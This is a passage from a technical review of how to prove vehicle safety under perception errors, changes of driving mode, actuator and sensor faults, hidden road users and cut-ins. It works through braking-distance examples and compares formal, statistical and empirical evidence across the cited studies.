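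With both changes, the induction is valid again, because the true state is always among the states considered. The second condition adds no restriction if the backup policy is full braking, because full braking does not depend on the estimate. But a policy that steers towards the lane centre may steer the wrong way if the estimated position is wrong.

For the braking car, one formula can combine all these allowances. The table uses exact stopping distances, without the extra margin a network would add, and each row includes the allowances from the rows above it.

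| Allowance | Measured gap required at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0 |
| Brakes may deliver only 7 m/s² | 28.6 |
| Braking may start 0.5 s late | 38.6 |
| True speed may be 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 40.3 |
| True gap may be 2 m shorter than measured | 42.3 |

Delay accounts for more than half of the increase, so faster processing would help this car more than a better distance sensor.

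Existing methods with guarantees go only a little beyond this example. According to *VISION-SLS* (2026), model-based methods are mainly limited to linear systems with few variables, or they separate estimation from control. This separation rules out actions meant to improve the estimate, such as edging forward at a blind corner.

### Bounded image changes and missed objects

With a camera, η is hard to determine because a neural network has to turn thousands of pixel values into a distance. The solvers from the earlier sections can provide a limited guarantee that, for a given image, the estimated distance changes by at most r metres if no pixel changes by more than a small amount δ.

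This property concerns only how much the estimate changes, so the estimate for the original image may already be wrong. The permitted changes also don't resemble most of the image changes that occur on a road. A raindrop on the lens changes a few pixels by far more than δ, and the light at dusk changes nearly every pixel.

Neither kind of bound protects against an unrecognised object. If the network misses a stopped lorry, the estimated state omits it, and the filter evaluates V for an empty road. No finite η covers this error. The robustness proof may still succeed, because a network that misses the lorry in one image can miss it in every similar image, which makes its output stable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows a simulated scene in bad weather in which the detector fails to find a vehicle.

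Engineers can still use the certificate to work out what the detector has to achieve. With the allowances in the table and the car travelling at 20 m/s, the detector must report every obstacle by the time the measured gap is 42.3 m. Engineers can test this requirement on recorded drives, but the result is a measured miss rate, with the usual limits of sampling.

### Proofs with a camera model in the loop

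A solver needs a formula for every part of the system, but no formula turns a vehicle's state into a camera image. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate the image from the state. The solver can then analyze the whole loop, from state to image, estimated distance, braking command and next state.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied this method to a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Every 0.05 s, a perception network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a neural controller uses the estimate and the car's true speed to choose how hard to brake.

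This is the emergency braking system from the section on solvers, where earlier work had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells of starting states undecided. For greyscale images, the new procedure settled all 10,000 cells, verifying 6,536 and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, nearly all of it on the previously undecided cells.

Most of the crashes result from the limits of the brakes rather than from camera errors. The modelled car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so in about 32 per cent of the starting rectangle it can't stop in time even with perfect perception. Crash cells make up 35 per cent of the rectangle, and a cell counts as a crash cell if even one of its starting states leads to a crash. Perception and control together therefore add few crashes to those the brakes make unavoidable, at least in this model.

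In the model, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the controller doesn't brake, so it always stops within the 11.9 seconds covered by the proof. The proof's time limit therefore doesn't matter in the model, but it could matter for a real car, which may hold its speed if its driving system misses an obstacle. The model also contains no disturbance, so the proof assumes the second premise of the filter theorem.

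For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained their own image generator. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, and the proof covers every combination within chosen limits. After 550 hours, they had verified 4,677 cells, found crashes in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of them not yet analysed. These results used a simpler perception network than the benchmark's original. In a separate test that gave each network ten hours, the solver verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with one of the original size. The larger network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m.

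Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, generate one image per state. They argue that random inputs to an image generator have no physical meaning, so their limits have to be wide and the solver must consider images that the camera would never produce. On their braking task, the older, random-input generator made the computed safety limits almost four times as wide. Akinwande and colleagues object that a single image per state leaves out the variation that makes camera systems hard to verify. Both have a point, but the missing variation seems to me the more serious problem for a car that drives in changing light.

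The braking task of Geng and colleagues covers a much smaller set of situations. The car starts 6 to 8 m from a stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, and the analysis covers two seconds. But it allows for uncertain brakes, with a full-command deceleration anywhere from 8 to 10 m/s² plus a small constant drag. Using generated images instead of recorded frames changed the simulated trajectories by an average of 4.45 per cent of the range of each state variable, the largest difference among their four tasks.

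Both proofs apply to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Both groups trained their generators on simulated driving scenes, and neither proof covers objects that were absent from those scenes.

Both groups also verify complete drives from given starting states, without a learned certificate. Checking the invariance condition instead would require only one pass through the image generator rather than up to 238, which might make larger perception networks feasible to verify. But the condition would have to hold for every image the generator can produce at every certified state.

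### Margins that follow the uncertainty

Miao and colleagues adapt the correction to each observation, whereas a fixed error limit has to allow for fog even on a clear day. They start from a perception contract, which assigns to every true state a set of observations that the perception system may produce. Conformance requires that the real observation always lies in this set, and correctness requires that the controller keeps the vehicle in its invariant set whichever of these observations it receives. A solver can check correctness, but researchers check conformance on data, because nobody has a complete description of how cameras and weather interact.

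While driving, the car has an observation and must infer which states could have produced it, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. They train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range instead of a single answer, to estimate these states. The controller then acts on the riskiest one. If the measured gap is 30 m but the true gap could be anything from 26 to 34 m, the controller acts as if it were 26 m.

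Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated adaptive cruise control in different weather and road conditions. It prevented the violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had violated safety, and the corrected drives took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to imperfect conformance, meaning that the true state lay outside the estimated range.

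An adaptive margin therefore depends on calibration. If a network outputs ranges that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, they must do so in the conditions where the car is driving. A network trained mostly in clear weather may give a narrow range in fog, when a wide one is needed. Zheng and colleagues set the same condition for systems that infer another driver's intention, for example by treating a cut-in as certain once its probability exceeds 95 per cent.

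Conformal prediction, which Lin and Bansal used for learned value functions, can also set the width of this range. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) cites work that uses it for perception, including error limits that vary with the state. But even a perfectly calibrated 95 per cent range misses the true value in one estimate out of 20, or once every two seconds on average at ten estimates a second. In fog, the misses are likely to cluster.

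A varying margin also creates a problem for the induction, even when every range is correct. Suppose a car at 20 m/s measures a gap of 32 m with an error of at most 2 m. The worst-case gap is 30 m, so the worst-case value is 25 − 30 = −5. A tenth of a second later the car measures 30 m, but low sun has increased the possible error to 8 m. The worst-case gap is now 22 m and the worst-case value is 25 − 22 = +3, so the car appears to have left the certified region in one step.

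Here the filter can recover the guarantee by storing the previous estimate. If the gap was at least 30 m a tenth of a second ago and the car has since travelled 2 m towards a stationary obstacle, the gap is still at least 28 m, whatever the new image shows. This works only for obstacles that the car has already detected. If the obstacle can move, the stored lower bound becomes less useful with every step.

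## Why a proof for one driving condition fails when conditions change

The margins in the previous section cover errors that stay within fixed limits, such as brakes slightly weaker than assumed. Ice, a burst tyre or a failed camera goes far beyond the limits an engineer would choose for ordinary driving. Zheng and colleagues describe such events with modes. A mode is a discrete condition, such as dry road, icy road or failed sensor, and each mode m has its own dynamics, constraint and measurements:

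x_{t+1} = f_m(x_t, u_t), h_m(x_t) ≤ 0, y_t = g_m(x_t).

Here y is the sensor output. Another rule determines the next mode from the current state, the current mode and factors outside the car's control. A contingency is a safety-relevant change of mode. Engineers know in advance what forms it can take, but not when it will happen or how likely it is. Small sensor noise is not a contingency, because it occurs within a single mode.

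A change in driving conditions can change the problem the car faces, so that an earlier proof is still correct but no longer applies. Ice changes the car's dynamics but not the constraint. A parked van that hides a pedestrian crossing changes the constraint, because the car has to allow for someone behind the van, even though it moves as before. The loss of satellite positioning changes only the measurements.

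### The same state in a new mode

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. On a dry road its stopping distance is 25 m, so its value is 25 − 30 = −5. If the road turns to ice and full braking yields only 2 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 400/4 = 100 m and the value rises to 100 − 30 = +70.

Suppose the road stays dry but a stationary obstacle appears 15 m ahead, such as a crate that has fallen off a lorry. The car has to stop 15 m earlier than before, so the constraint changes from −d ≤ 0 to 15 − d ≤ 0. The value becomes 25 + 15 − 30 = +10.

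| Event | What changes | Value (m) | Impact speed under full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | −5 | no impact |
| Ice | dynamics | +70 | 16.7 |
| New obstacle at 15 m | constraint | +10 | 12.6 |

The speed and the gap do not change at the moment of the switch, but no input in the model can now prevent a crash. One could also model the new obstacle as a sudden jump in the gap from 30 m to 15 m, with the same result. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) states that classical reachability analysis leaves out both mode switches and such state jumps.

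A sensor failure leaves the car slightly more time. If the camera fails when the car has seen 30 m of clear road ahead, the end of that stretch has to count as an obstacle. The value is still −5, but it rises by 1 for every metre the car travels at constant speed, so at 20 m/s the car has a quarter of a second to start braking.

### States from which no action helps

Zheng and colleagues define the *inevitable failure set* of a mode as the set of states from which every allowed input leads to a violation. It contains the states where the optimal value for that mode is positive.

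If a car travelling at v m/s can only brake, a crash is inevitable on a dry road when the gap ahead, d metres, is less than v²/16, and on ice when it is less than v²/4. For speeds up to 20 m/s and gaps up to 100 m, ice increases the share of states in which a crash is inevitable from 8 to 33 per cent. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap is in one of the 25 per cent of states that are safe on a dry road but lead to a crash on ice.

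A safety filter can only choose among the car's inputs, and in the inevitable failure set none of them avoids the violation. A crash there therefore doesn't show that the filter or the proof was faulty. The avoidable mistake came earlier, when the car entered a state that was safe only while the road stayed dry. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, observed this with a real car that slid off an icy bend. They concluded that no manoeuvre could have saved the car once it was on the ice, and that it needed to drive differently beforehand.

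A value function for the new mode is still useful after the change has put the vehicle in the unsafe set. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) simulates a vehicle that has to evade a pursuer. A fault cuts the vehicle's maximum turn rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, which puts its current state in the unsafe set. A controller that uses the new limit delays the collision until the fault clears, and the vehicle narrowly escapes. With the old value function, the vehicle keeps heading for its goal, turns away too late and collides. The escape depends on the fault clearing in time, which no certificate can guarantee.

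### What a proof across modes requires

Suppose each mode m has its own certificate V_m and backup policy. A proof that remains valid when modes change has two parts:

- **Within each mode:** V_m satisfies constraint satisfaction and forward invariance for that mode's dynamics, constraint and backup policy.
- **At each permitted switch from m to n:** if V_m(x) ≤ 0, then V_n(x) ≤ 0.

The induction from the first section then works again, because a switch from m to n leaves the car in n's certified region, where the next step starts. This assumes that the filter always has the correct current mode. If the switch also changes the state, as when a car cuts in and shortens the gap, V_n must be zero or less at the new state.

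A solver can check the switching condition with the two-output method described earlier, using V_m and V_n as the outputs. This check doesn't involve the dynamics, so it should usually be easier than the invariance check.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) states a related requirement for systems whose own state determines when the mode changes. The same control input must keep the system in the certified region if the mode stays the same and take it into the next mode's certified region if the mode changes, whatever the disturbance. For such systems, this condition has to hold only at states where a switch occurs. A car can hit ice in any state, so for driving the condition has to hold throughout the certified region.

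The dry-road certificate fails the condition at many states, including a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 30 m. The designer can repair it by treating the loss of certification on ice as a violation, which means replacing the dry-road constraint with max{h_dry, V_ice} and computing a new certificate. For the braking car, the new certificate is v²/4 − d, the same as the ice certificate.

If the road may turn icy at any moment, a car 30 m from the obstacle must stay below √120 ≈ 11 m/s, even while the road is dry. The dry-road proof alone would allow 21.9 m/s. A robust certificate for every deceleration from 2 to 8 m/s² would also limit the car to 11 m/s, so widening the model's error bounds to include ice would not let it go any faster.

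If an obstacle may appear 15 m ahead at any moment, the car must never exceed √(16 × 15) ≈ 15.5 m/s, even on an empty road. If the road may also turn icy, the limit falls to 7.7 m/s. If an obstacle may appear at any distance, however short, only stationary states can be certified. The engineer therefore has to specify which contingencies can occur and how severe each can be.

The switching condition also depends on whether the mode change can reverse. A burst tyre does not repair itself, so the certified region for the healthy car only has to fit inside the region for the damaged one. Ice comes and goes along a road, so the condition has to hold in both directions, and the two regions must be identical because each has to fit inside the other.

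### The number of modes

Ten independent faults, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modes. In a mode with k faults, 10 − k others can still begin, so there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 single-fault onsets across all modes. Each onset needs its own switching condition. These conditions also cover simultaneous faults, because a state that stays certified after the first onset stays certified after the next.

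The computation may be manageable for small models. Clement and colleagues needed 29 minutes to train and verify a certificate for their small racing car. At that rate, one computer could train and verify 1,024 certificates in about three weeks.

The bigger problem is excess caution, because each mode's certified region has to fit inside the regions of all modes that can follow it. The region for a car with no faults therefore has to fit inside the region for a car with all ten. If a car with all ten faults can neither brake nor steer, the certified region may contain only states in which the car is stationary.

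Designers can limit the number of simultaneous faults that the proof covers. With at most one fault, there are 11 modes and 10 onsets. With at most two, there are 56 modes and 100 onsets. Covering only one fault means assuming that a second never begins before the car has stopped safely.

### Warning times and holding times

*Safety Control with Preview Automaton* (Liu and Ozay, 2019) includes limits on the timing of mode switches in the calculation. Its model specifies which modes can follow each other, the minimum time each mode lasts, and how much warning the controller gets before each switch.

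The algorithm first computes the largest invariant set for each mode that the system never leaves once entered. It then repeatedly shrinks the sets for the other modes, keeping only states from which the system can stay safe until a warning comes and then reach the next mode's set before the switch. If the algorithm terminates, it gives the largest possible safe set for every mode, but it may never terminate when the states are continuous.

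Liu and Ozay also prove that only the shortest possible warning matters. If a camera usually detects ice three seconds ahead but sometimes only half a second ahead, the proof has to assume half a second of warning.

Suppose the braking car gets a warning τ seconds before the ice and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². It slows to v − 8τ and travels vτ − 4τ² before it reaches the ice, where it has to be in the ice region. If it is still moving by then, the required gap at the time of the warning is

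(v − 8τ)²/4 + vτ − 4τ².

| Warning (s) | Gap required at 20 m/s (m) | Highest speed at 30 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 52 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 28 | 20.5 |

With two seconds of warning before conditions change, a car can drive almost as fast as the dry-road proof allows. Maps and forward cameras can provide this warning for bends and hills. A tyre may burst without warning, so a proof that covers bursts must assume a warning time of zero.

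In Liu and Ozay's cruise-control example, the car must keep its speed between 31.95 and 32 m/s while the road alternates between level stretches and slopes of about 30 degrees up or down. They chose these extreme numbers to make the task hard. No safe set exists if the slope can vary arbitrarily across the whole range. With a warning of one time step (0.1 s) and a holding time of two steps, the whole speed range becomes safe.

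But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the warning. If the controller does not know the slope, the speed after one step is uncertain by about 1 m/s, or 20 times the permitted range. Knowing the current type of slope reduces the uncertainty to less than 0.02 m/s, which would be enough even without a warning.

In the lane-keeping example, the car drives at 30 m/s through curves. Their curvature is divided into five ranges and can only switch between neighbouring ones. Longer holding times enlarged the safe set more than longer warnings did. With a holding time of five steps, extending the warning from one step to five enlarged the set only very slightly.

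### Detecting the new mode

Without a warning, the filter can detect the new mode only after the switch. If the car holds its speed on the ice for half a second before detecting the change, the limit at 30 m falls from 11 to 10 m/s, because 10²/4 + 10 × 0.5 = 30. Faster detection can raise the limit back towards 11 m/s but not above it.

Zheng and colleagues criticise many fallback methods for assuming instant fault detection. Real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, as when a camera slowly loses its calibration, so the supervisor may react late or switch back and forth between modes.

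A controller can also estimate the road condition continuously. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) updates a probability distribution over the road's friction coefficient as the car drives. In 30 test scenarios on dry, wet and icy roads, the car always stayed in its lane with either this controller or a non-adaptive safe controller. Only the normal controller failed, because it ignored the limits of tyre force. Adapting therefore affected the balance between speed and estimated safety rather than whether the car stayed in its lane. Each scenario had its own friction value, so these runs did not test a sudden change from dry road to ice.

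### Certificates that take friction as an input

Training a separate network for every level of friction would be wasteful. Borquez and colleagues instead treat such a parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, and train a single network on all its values. For the braking car, the equivalent is

V(v, d, a) = v²/(2a) − d,

where a is the available deceleration. At 20 m/s and 30 m, it gives −5 for a = 8 and +70 for a = 2, so the filter can use the right value as soon as it knows about the ice.

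This function provides the first part of the proof, a certificate for each mode, but does not establish the switching condition, because it is valid only while *a* keeps its present value. To cover sudden ice, the designer would have to allow *a* to fall from 8 to 2 at any step during training and verification, which would again limit the speed to 11 m/s.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger version for a car model with eight state variables. Its network also takes as input the friction coefficient, the strength of possible disturbances, and the track boundaries up to 254 m ahead. In simulation, the resulting filter kept the car within the boundaries of 11 tracks not used in training, at every friction level tested. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate for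 certificates trained on the particular track. The filter also kept a full-size car within the track boundaries near the limit of grip.

Sahin and colleagues call their function an uncertified certificate because nobody has proved that its conditions hold. They also keep friction constant over the 12-second horizon, and they trained the network only on friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. That range excludes the values Alsterda and colleagues used for snow (0.25) and polished ice (0.10).

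### Plans with one continuation per mode

A certificate has to cover every state and every permitted switch in advance. A branching planner considers only the present situation. Zheng and colleagues describe the general form, which the car repeats at every time step:

1. The planner computes one continuation for each sequence of modes that it considers possible.
2. All continuations use the same inputs until the car can tell the modes apart.
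3. Each continuation satisfies its own mode's constraint at every step and ends in a certified region for its final mode.
4. The car carries out the first shared input, takes new measurements and plans again.

A plan, like the simulated backups in the first section, covers only a few seconds, so it has to end in a region where the car can stay safe. If the plan ends with the car in mode n and V_n ≤ 0, the certificate applies from that point. For serious faults, the end region is typically a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop on the hard shoulder.

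Knowing where a contingency can occur makes this approach much less cautious. If ice is possible only on the last 20 m before the obstacle, the car has to enter that stretch at no more than √80 ≈ 8.9 m/s. Slowing from 20 m/s to this speed on the dry part takes 20 m, so the car needs a gap of 40 m instead of 100 m. If ice can form anywhere at any moment, the branch for ice has to remain feasible after every shared step, and the planner gets the same speed as the certificate, 11 m/s.

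Alsterda and colleagues tested the principle on a real car, using one 12-second plan for snow and another for ice, with the same first steering command. On a snowy bend at 5 m/s, the car swung wide and turned in early so that it could still follow the bend if the snow gave way to ice. Computing the two plans took 11 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.5 for a single plan. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) later used the method to steer a full-size vehicle around an obstacle that suddenly appeared.

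When the bend really was icy, the prepared car drifted 20 cm over the edge of the road, while the unprepared one lost control. This is a large improvement but not a guarantee, because the planner could cross the road edge at a penalty and its plans did not have to end in a certified region. Its simplified tyre model also sometimes predicted more force than the ice allowed. Alsterda and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down might have been the simplest solution, but their planner controlled only the steering.

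Two planners from 2026 use reachability to keep a recovery area within reach. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) follows its normal plan until a trigger occurs, then switches to a value-function controller that steers the robot to a recovery area within a time limit. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) trains a network that computes a new recovery region each time the robot's sensors detect another obstacle. Its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to one map of obstacles at a time. If a new obstacle appears too close, the robot may already be outside the new region.

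The number of continuations limits every branching planner. With ten possible faults and ten time steps, there are 101 continuations if at most one fault begins, and more than 10³⁰ if any combination of faults can begin or clear at every step. Planners therefore discard most continuations, and their guarantee covers only the ones they keep. Probabilities can help decide which continuations to keep and how much each should count in choosing a route, but the plan has to be safe in every continuation it keeps, including unlikely ones.

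The planner also has to predict when the car will be able to tell the modes apart. If the predicted time is too early, the car may have to choose between continuations before it can identify the mode. If it is too late, the car has to use inputs that suit all modes for longer, and drives more cautiously than necessary. On the 20 m stretch of possible ice, a car that holds its speed for half a second before it detects the ice has to enter at 8 m/s instead of 8.9 m/s. Some newer planners use reachability analysis to compute the latest moment at which every continuation is still safe, and keep the branches together no longer than that.

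## Which emergencies and faults are covered by proofs

Zheng and colleagues label the methods in their review as formal, probabilistic or empirical. A formal result covers every case that its assumptions allow, a probabilistic result bounds how often a method fails under a chosen distribution, and an empirical result reports what happened in tests. Most methods labelled formal use certificates that engineers derived by hand, or plans that the car checks while driving. Learned certificates for faults also exist, but a theorem about an ideally trained network is easily mistaken for a proof about the actual one.

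### Ice and burst tyres

For the braking car, a single small network can cover sudden ice. Full braking on ice yields 2 m/s², so the slope condition becomes N′(v) ≥ v/2, and

V̂ = 5v + 5·max(0, v − 10) − d

satisfies it at speeds up to 20 m/s. On a dry road the brakes make V̂ fall even faster, so the road can change in either direction without taking the car out of the region. At 20 m/s, the function requires a gap of 150 m, although the car needs only 100 m to stop on ice.

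This works because weak brakes are always the worst case for a car that only brakes. A car that steers has no such worst case, as Sahin and colleagues found when they gave their learned filter the wrong friction coefficient. They simulated 81 combinations of true and assumed friction, with 30 runs each. The filter kept the car on the track in every run when the assumed value was right or wrong by no more than about 0.10. Larger errors led to failures in both directions:

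| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

The filter intervenes too late if it assumes too much grip, but if it assumes too little, it makes corrections suited to a slippery road, which can take a car with better grip off the track. A designer therefore can't cover a range of friction by verifying only the lowest value, although that works for the braking car.

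In the tests on a full-size car, a professional driver tried to leave the track, and the filter changed his commands 84 per cent of the time and kept the car inside. But the pavement was always dry, and the assumed friction was never wrong by more than 0.12. The monitored property also covers only the car's centre of gravity, so almost half the car's width could be over the edge without counting as a violation. The evidence from real ice comes from the branching planner of Alsterda and colleagues, which had no proof and let the car drift 20 cm off the road.

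A burst tyre reduces grip and can also pull the car to one side. Zheng and colleagues describe a method by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) that shares the steering between the car and a human driver, and gives the driver less control the more he panics. The method offers little help to a driverless car.

### Failed brakes and steering

The guarantee that can be proved for an actuator failure depends on how much control remains. If the braking car has two independent brake circuits that each provide half the force, it can still brake at 4 m/s² after one fails. A certificate that allows for this failure at any moment limits the car to 15.5 m/s at a gap of 30 m, compared with 21.9 m/s if both circuits are assumed to keep working. If the car has only one circuit, a failure leaves it with no brakes, and the certificate can cover only a stationary car.

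Redundant hardware therefore supports an assumption that the proof needs. Zheng and colleagues cite an example on the road, Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, which has redundant braking and steering. They add that switching between redundant systems can fail, and that research on safety algorithms rarely includes such failures.

The strongest formal result reported here for a failed actuator is from Zhang, Li and Clark (2025), who developed fault-tolerant control barrier functions and tested them on a model of a Boeing 747 whose rudder servos fail. For a car that loses its power steering, Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023) compute a path to a safe stop that needs only the limited steering torque still available. The closest learned counterpart is the value function of Borquez and colleagues for a vehicle that suddenly can't turn as sharply, but they tested it only in simulation and did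 not prove that its conditions hold.

### Failed or spoofed sensors

The most direct attempt at a learned certificate for faults comes from Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*. The controller knows which combinations of sensors might be wrong, but not which of them, if any, actually is. It works as follows:

1. For each possible fault, a separate algorithm estimates the state using only the sensors that this fault would leave intact.
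2. The controller looks for one input that satisfies the barrier inequality for all of these estimates. One estimate must come from sound sensors, so such an input is safe whichever fault has occurred.
3. If no such input exists, the controller compares conflicting estimates with one that uses neither set of suspect sensors, and discards the estimate that disagrees with it.

The third step is necessary because an action that is safe for one estimate may be unsafe for another. If one estimate places a pedestrian slightly left of the car's path and another slightly right, and the car can only steer, it may have no input that is safe for both.

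This method needs enough sensors to resolve disagreements between readings. In the main test, a robot has two readings for each position coordinate, and only the second can be faulty. If either could be faulty, discarding both would leave the robot without a position reading, and the theorem's assumptions would not hold.

The theorem guarantees that the robot stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever of the listed faults occurs, but only if the training loss is exactly zero and the spacing between training samples shrinks towards zero. Training used 32,768 states for the robot, which has three state variables, and 4,096 for a spacecraft with six. For the spacecraft, this is only four samples per axis, and on average about four of the 4,096 lie inside the zone around the target that it must not enter. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the falling loss that both certificates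 are valid, but a low loss on samples doesn't prove this.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the robot avoided a pedestrian despite a spoofed satellite receiver, while a robot whose certificate ignored faults hit the pedestrian. The paper shows one path for each controller. This is useful evidence that the idea works, but a solver still has to prove that the trained network satisfies the fault-tolerant inequality, including its terms for noise and estimation error.

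Proofs for hand-built methods cover a different part of the problem. Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) verified that their supervisor meets requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "if positioning fails, the car always switches to the safe-stop planner". Zheng and colleagues point out that such proofs treat driving as a set of discrete situations and so do not show that a real car can carry out the stop at high speed.

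Jonasson, Rogenfelt and colleagues (2020) validated a "Blind Safe Stop", which uses only wheel speed and steering angle to stop a car that has lost all external positioning. Braking harder reduces how far the car drifts sideways during such a stop. For example, if its heading is wrong by 0.01 radians (about half a degree), it drifts 25 cm during a 25 m emergency stop from 20 m/s. If it brakes gently from the same speed, at 2 m/s², it travels 100 m and drifts 1 m, which may take it out of its lane.

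### Road users hidden from view

Earlier work often handled a blind spot by placing an imaginary obstacle there, which can make a car stop when no one is there. Reachability analysis determines where a hidden person could be at each moment. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) compute an outer limit on these positions and plan so that the car can always brake safely.

Suppose a pedestrian behind a parked van is at least 2.5 m from the car's path when he comes into view, and walks at no more than 2 m/s. He then needs at least 1.25 s to reach the path. A car that is 4 m long and keeps its speed v can clear the crossing point in time if it is at most 1.25v − 4 metres away, and it can stop before that point if it is at least v²/16 metres away. One of the two is always possible if

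v²/16 ≤ 1.25v − 4,

which holds from 4 to 16 m/s. The car can drive past the van at 50 km/h without slowing down, whereas an imaginary pedestrian standing on the crossing point would have stopped it. (Below 4 m/s, a car that has almost reached the point may clear it too late, although it can also stop within a metre.)

The guarantee depends on the assumed speed. Someone on an e-scooter at 6 m/s would reach the path in about 0.4 s. In that case no speed satisfies the inequality, and the car would have to creep past the van.

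Zheng and colleagues report that, in two studies by Zheng, planners of this general kind ran in real time on vehicle hardware and accounted for hidden road users, with computing times of tens of milliseconds. They rate one study as formal and the other as probabilistic. Both planners work online, so neither provides a learned certificate that a solver has checked in advance.

### Cut-ins and fail-safe trajectories

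The best-developed formal method for traffic also works online. In Pek and Althoff (2021), the car keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready, which is a verified path to a safe state. As with the backup-based filters in the first section, the car starts a new manoeuvre only after verifying another fail-safe trajectory that continues from it. Otherwise, it follows the one it already has.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes how this check works in a larger decision system. Each driving behaviour supplies an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one. The verifier computes everywhere other road users could be at each moment and accepts the fail-safe trajectory only if it never overlaps with those places.

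The result of a proof depends on which actions by other drivers are considered possible. Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s and another cuts in ahead at 25 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the other driver may brake fully at any moment, the rear car needs a gap of (900 − 625)/16 ≈ 17 m. If the other driver is certain to hold a constant speed, 5²/16 ≈ 1.6 m is enough. A cut-in 10 m ahead therefore meets the second requirement but not the first.

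A driver in the next lane could also cut in and leave no gap. A car that prepares for everything other drivers could do may have no safe action left, which is known as the frozen robot problem. Fail-safe methods avoid this by assuming that other drivers follow the traffic rules, which excludes the most dangerous cut-ins. The proof then doesn't cover a driver who breaks the rules, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the fail-safe manoeuvre could itself cause a collision with that driver.

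Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) used reachability to keep an escape manoeuvre available while two cars weave through each other's lanes. According to Sahin and colleagues, the tests involved ordinary driving with a full-size vehicle and used value functions computed on a grid with few state variables. The work is unusual because it combines a reachability certificate with a real car interacting with traffic, though the certificate wasn't learned.

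*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) tries to reduce the caution by adjusting the assumptions during the drive. The set of positions a human driver could reach depends on the driver's possible control inputs and on the car's confidence in its model of the driver. The method updates this set as soon as either changes. Its two driving examples show safer interaction, but the car could still be too confident in its model when a driver who has behaved normally suddenly cuts in.

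### Scenes that the system misreads

Suppose the road ahead of the braking car leads into a flooded underpass, and the camera detects no solid object. The gap d is then large, V is strongly negative, and the filter lets the car drive into the water. The certificate can be correct for every state and still not prevent this, because no state variable represents water. An engineer could add water depth as a state variable, but would have to think of it beforehand.

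Methods for unfamiliar scenes therefore try to assess the scene directly from sensor data. Latent safety filters, such as that of Seo and colleagues (2025), apply a learned safety function to a compressed representation of the data and switch to a cautious policy when uncertainty is high. Engineers don't have to list every variable, but an error in the representation can make the filter miss a danger.

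Another approach uses foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) run a fast test that flags unusual scenes, then query a slower language model to choose a response. While the language model runs, a branching planner keeps several fallback manoeuvres feasible. If the language model takes 2 s to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m before it starts to brake and another 25 m while braking, so keeping the option to stop requires 65 m of clear road.

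A proof could cover this waiting period, which involves only the car's motion. The proof couldn't show that the fast test will detect a strange scene or that the language model will choose the right fallback. Sinha and colleagues tested the driving version in CARLA. *FORTRESS*, by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), generates new fallback plans for hazards such as closed roads. Zheng and colleagues rate all three methods as probabilistic and say that such methods generally have no formal proof that covers unrestricted errors of interpretation.

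The table below sorts the evidence for all six kinds of event. A dash means none of the works discussed above provides that kind of evidence.

| Event | Formal, within the model | Statistical | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice or burst tyre | braking car only | – | learned, full-size car on dry road (Sahin and colleagues); hand-built, real ice (Alsterda and colleagues) |
| Failed actuator | hand-built, aircraft model (Zhang, Li and Clark) | – | learned, simulation (Borquez and colleagues) |
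| Failed sensor | hand-built, switching logic only (Krook and colleagues) | – | learned, simulation (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Hidden road user | online braking plan (Nyberg and colleagues) | online planner | real-time runs on vehicle hardware |
| Cut-in | online fail-safe trajectory (Pek and Althoff) | – | hand-built, full-size car (Leung and colleagues) |
| Misread scene | – | latent filter and foundation models, as rated by Zheng and colleagues | simulation (Sinha and colleagues) |

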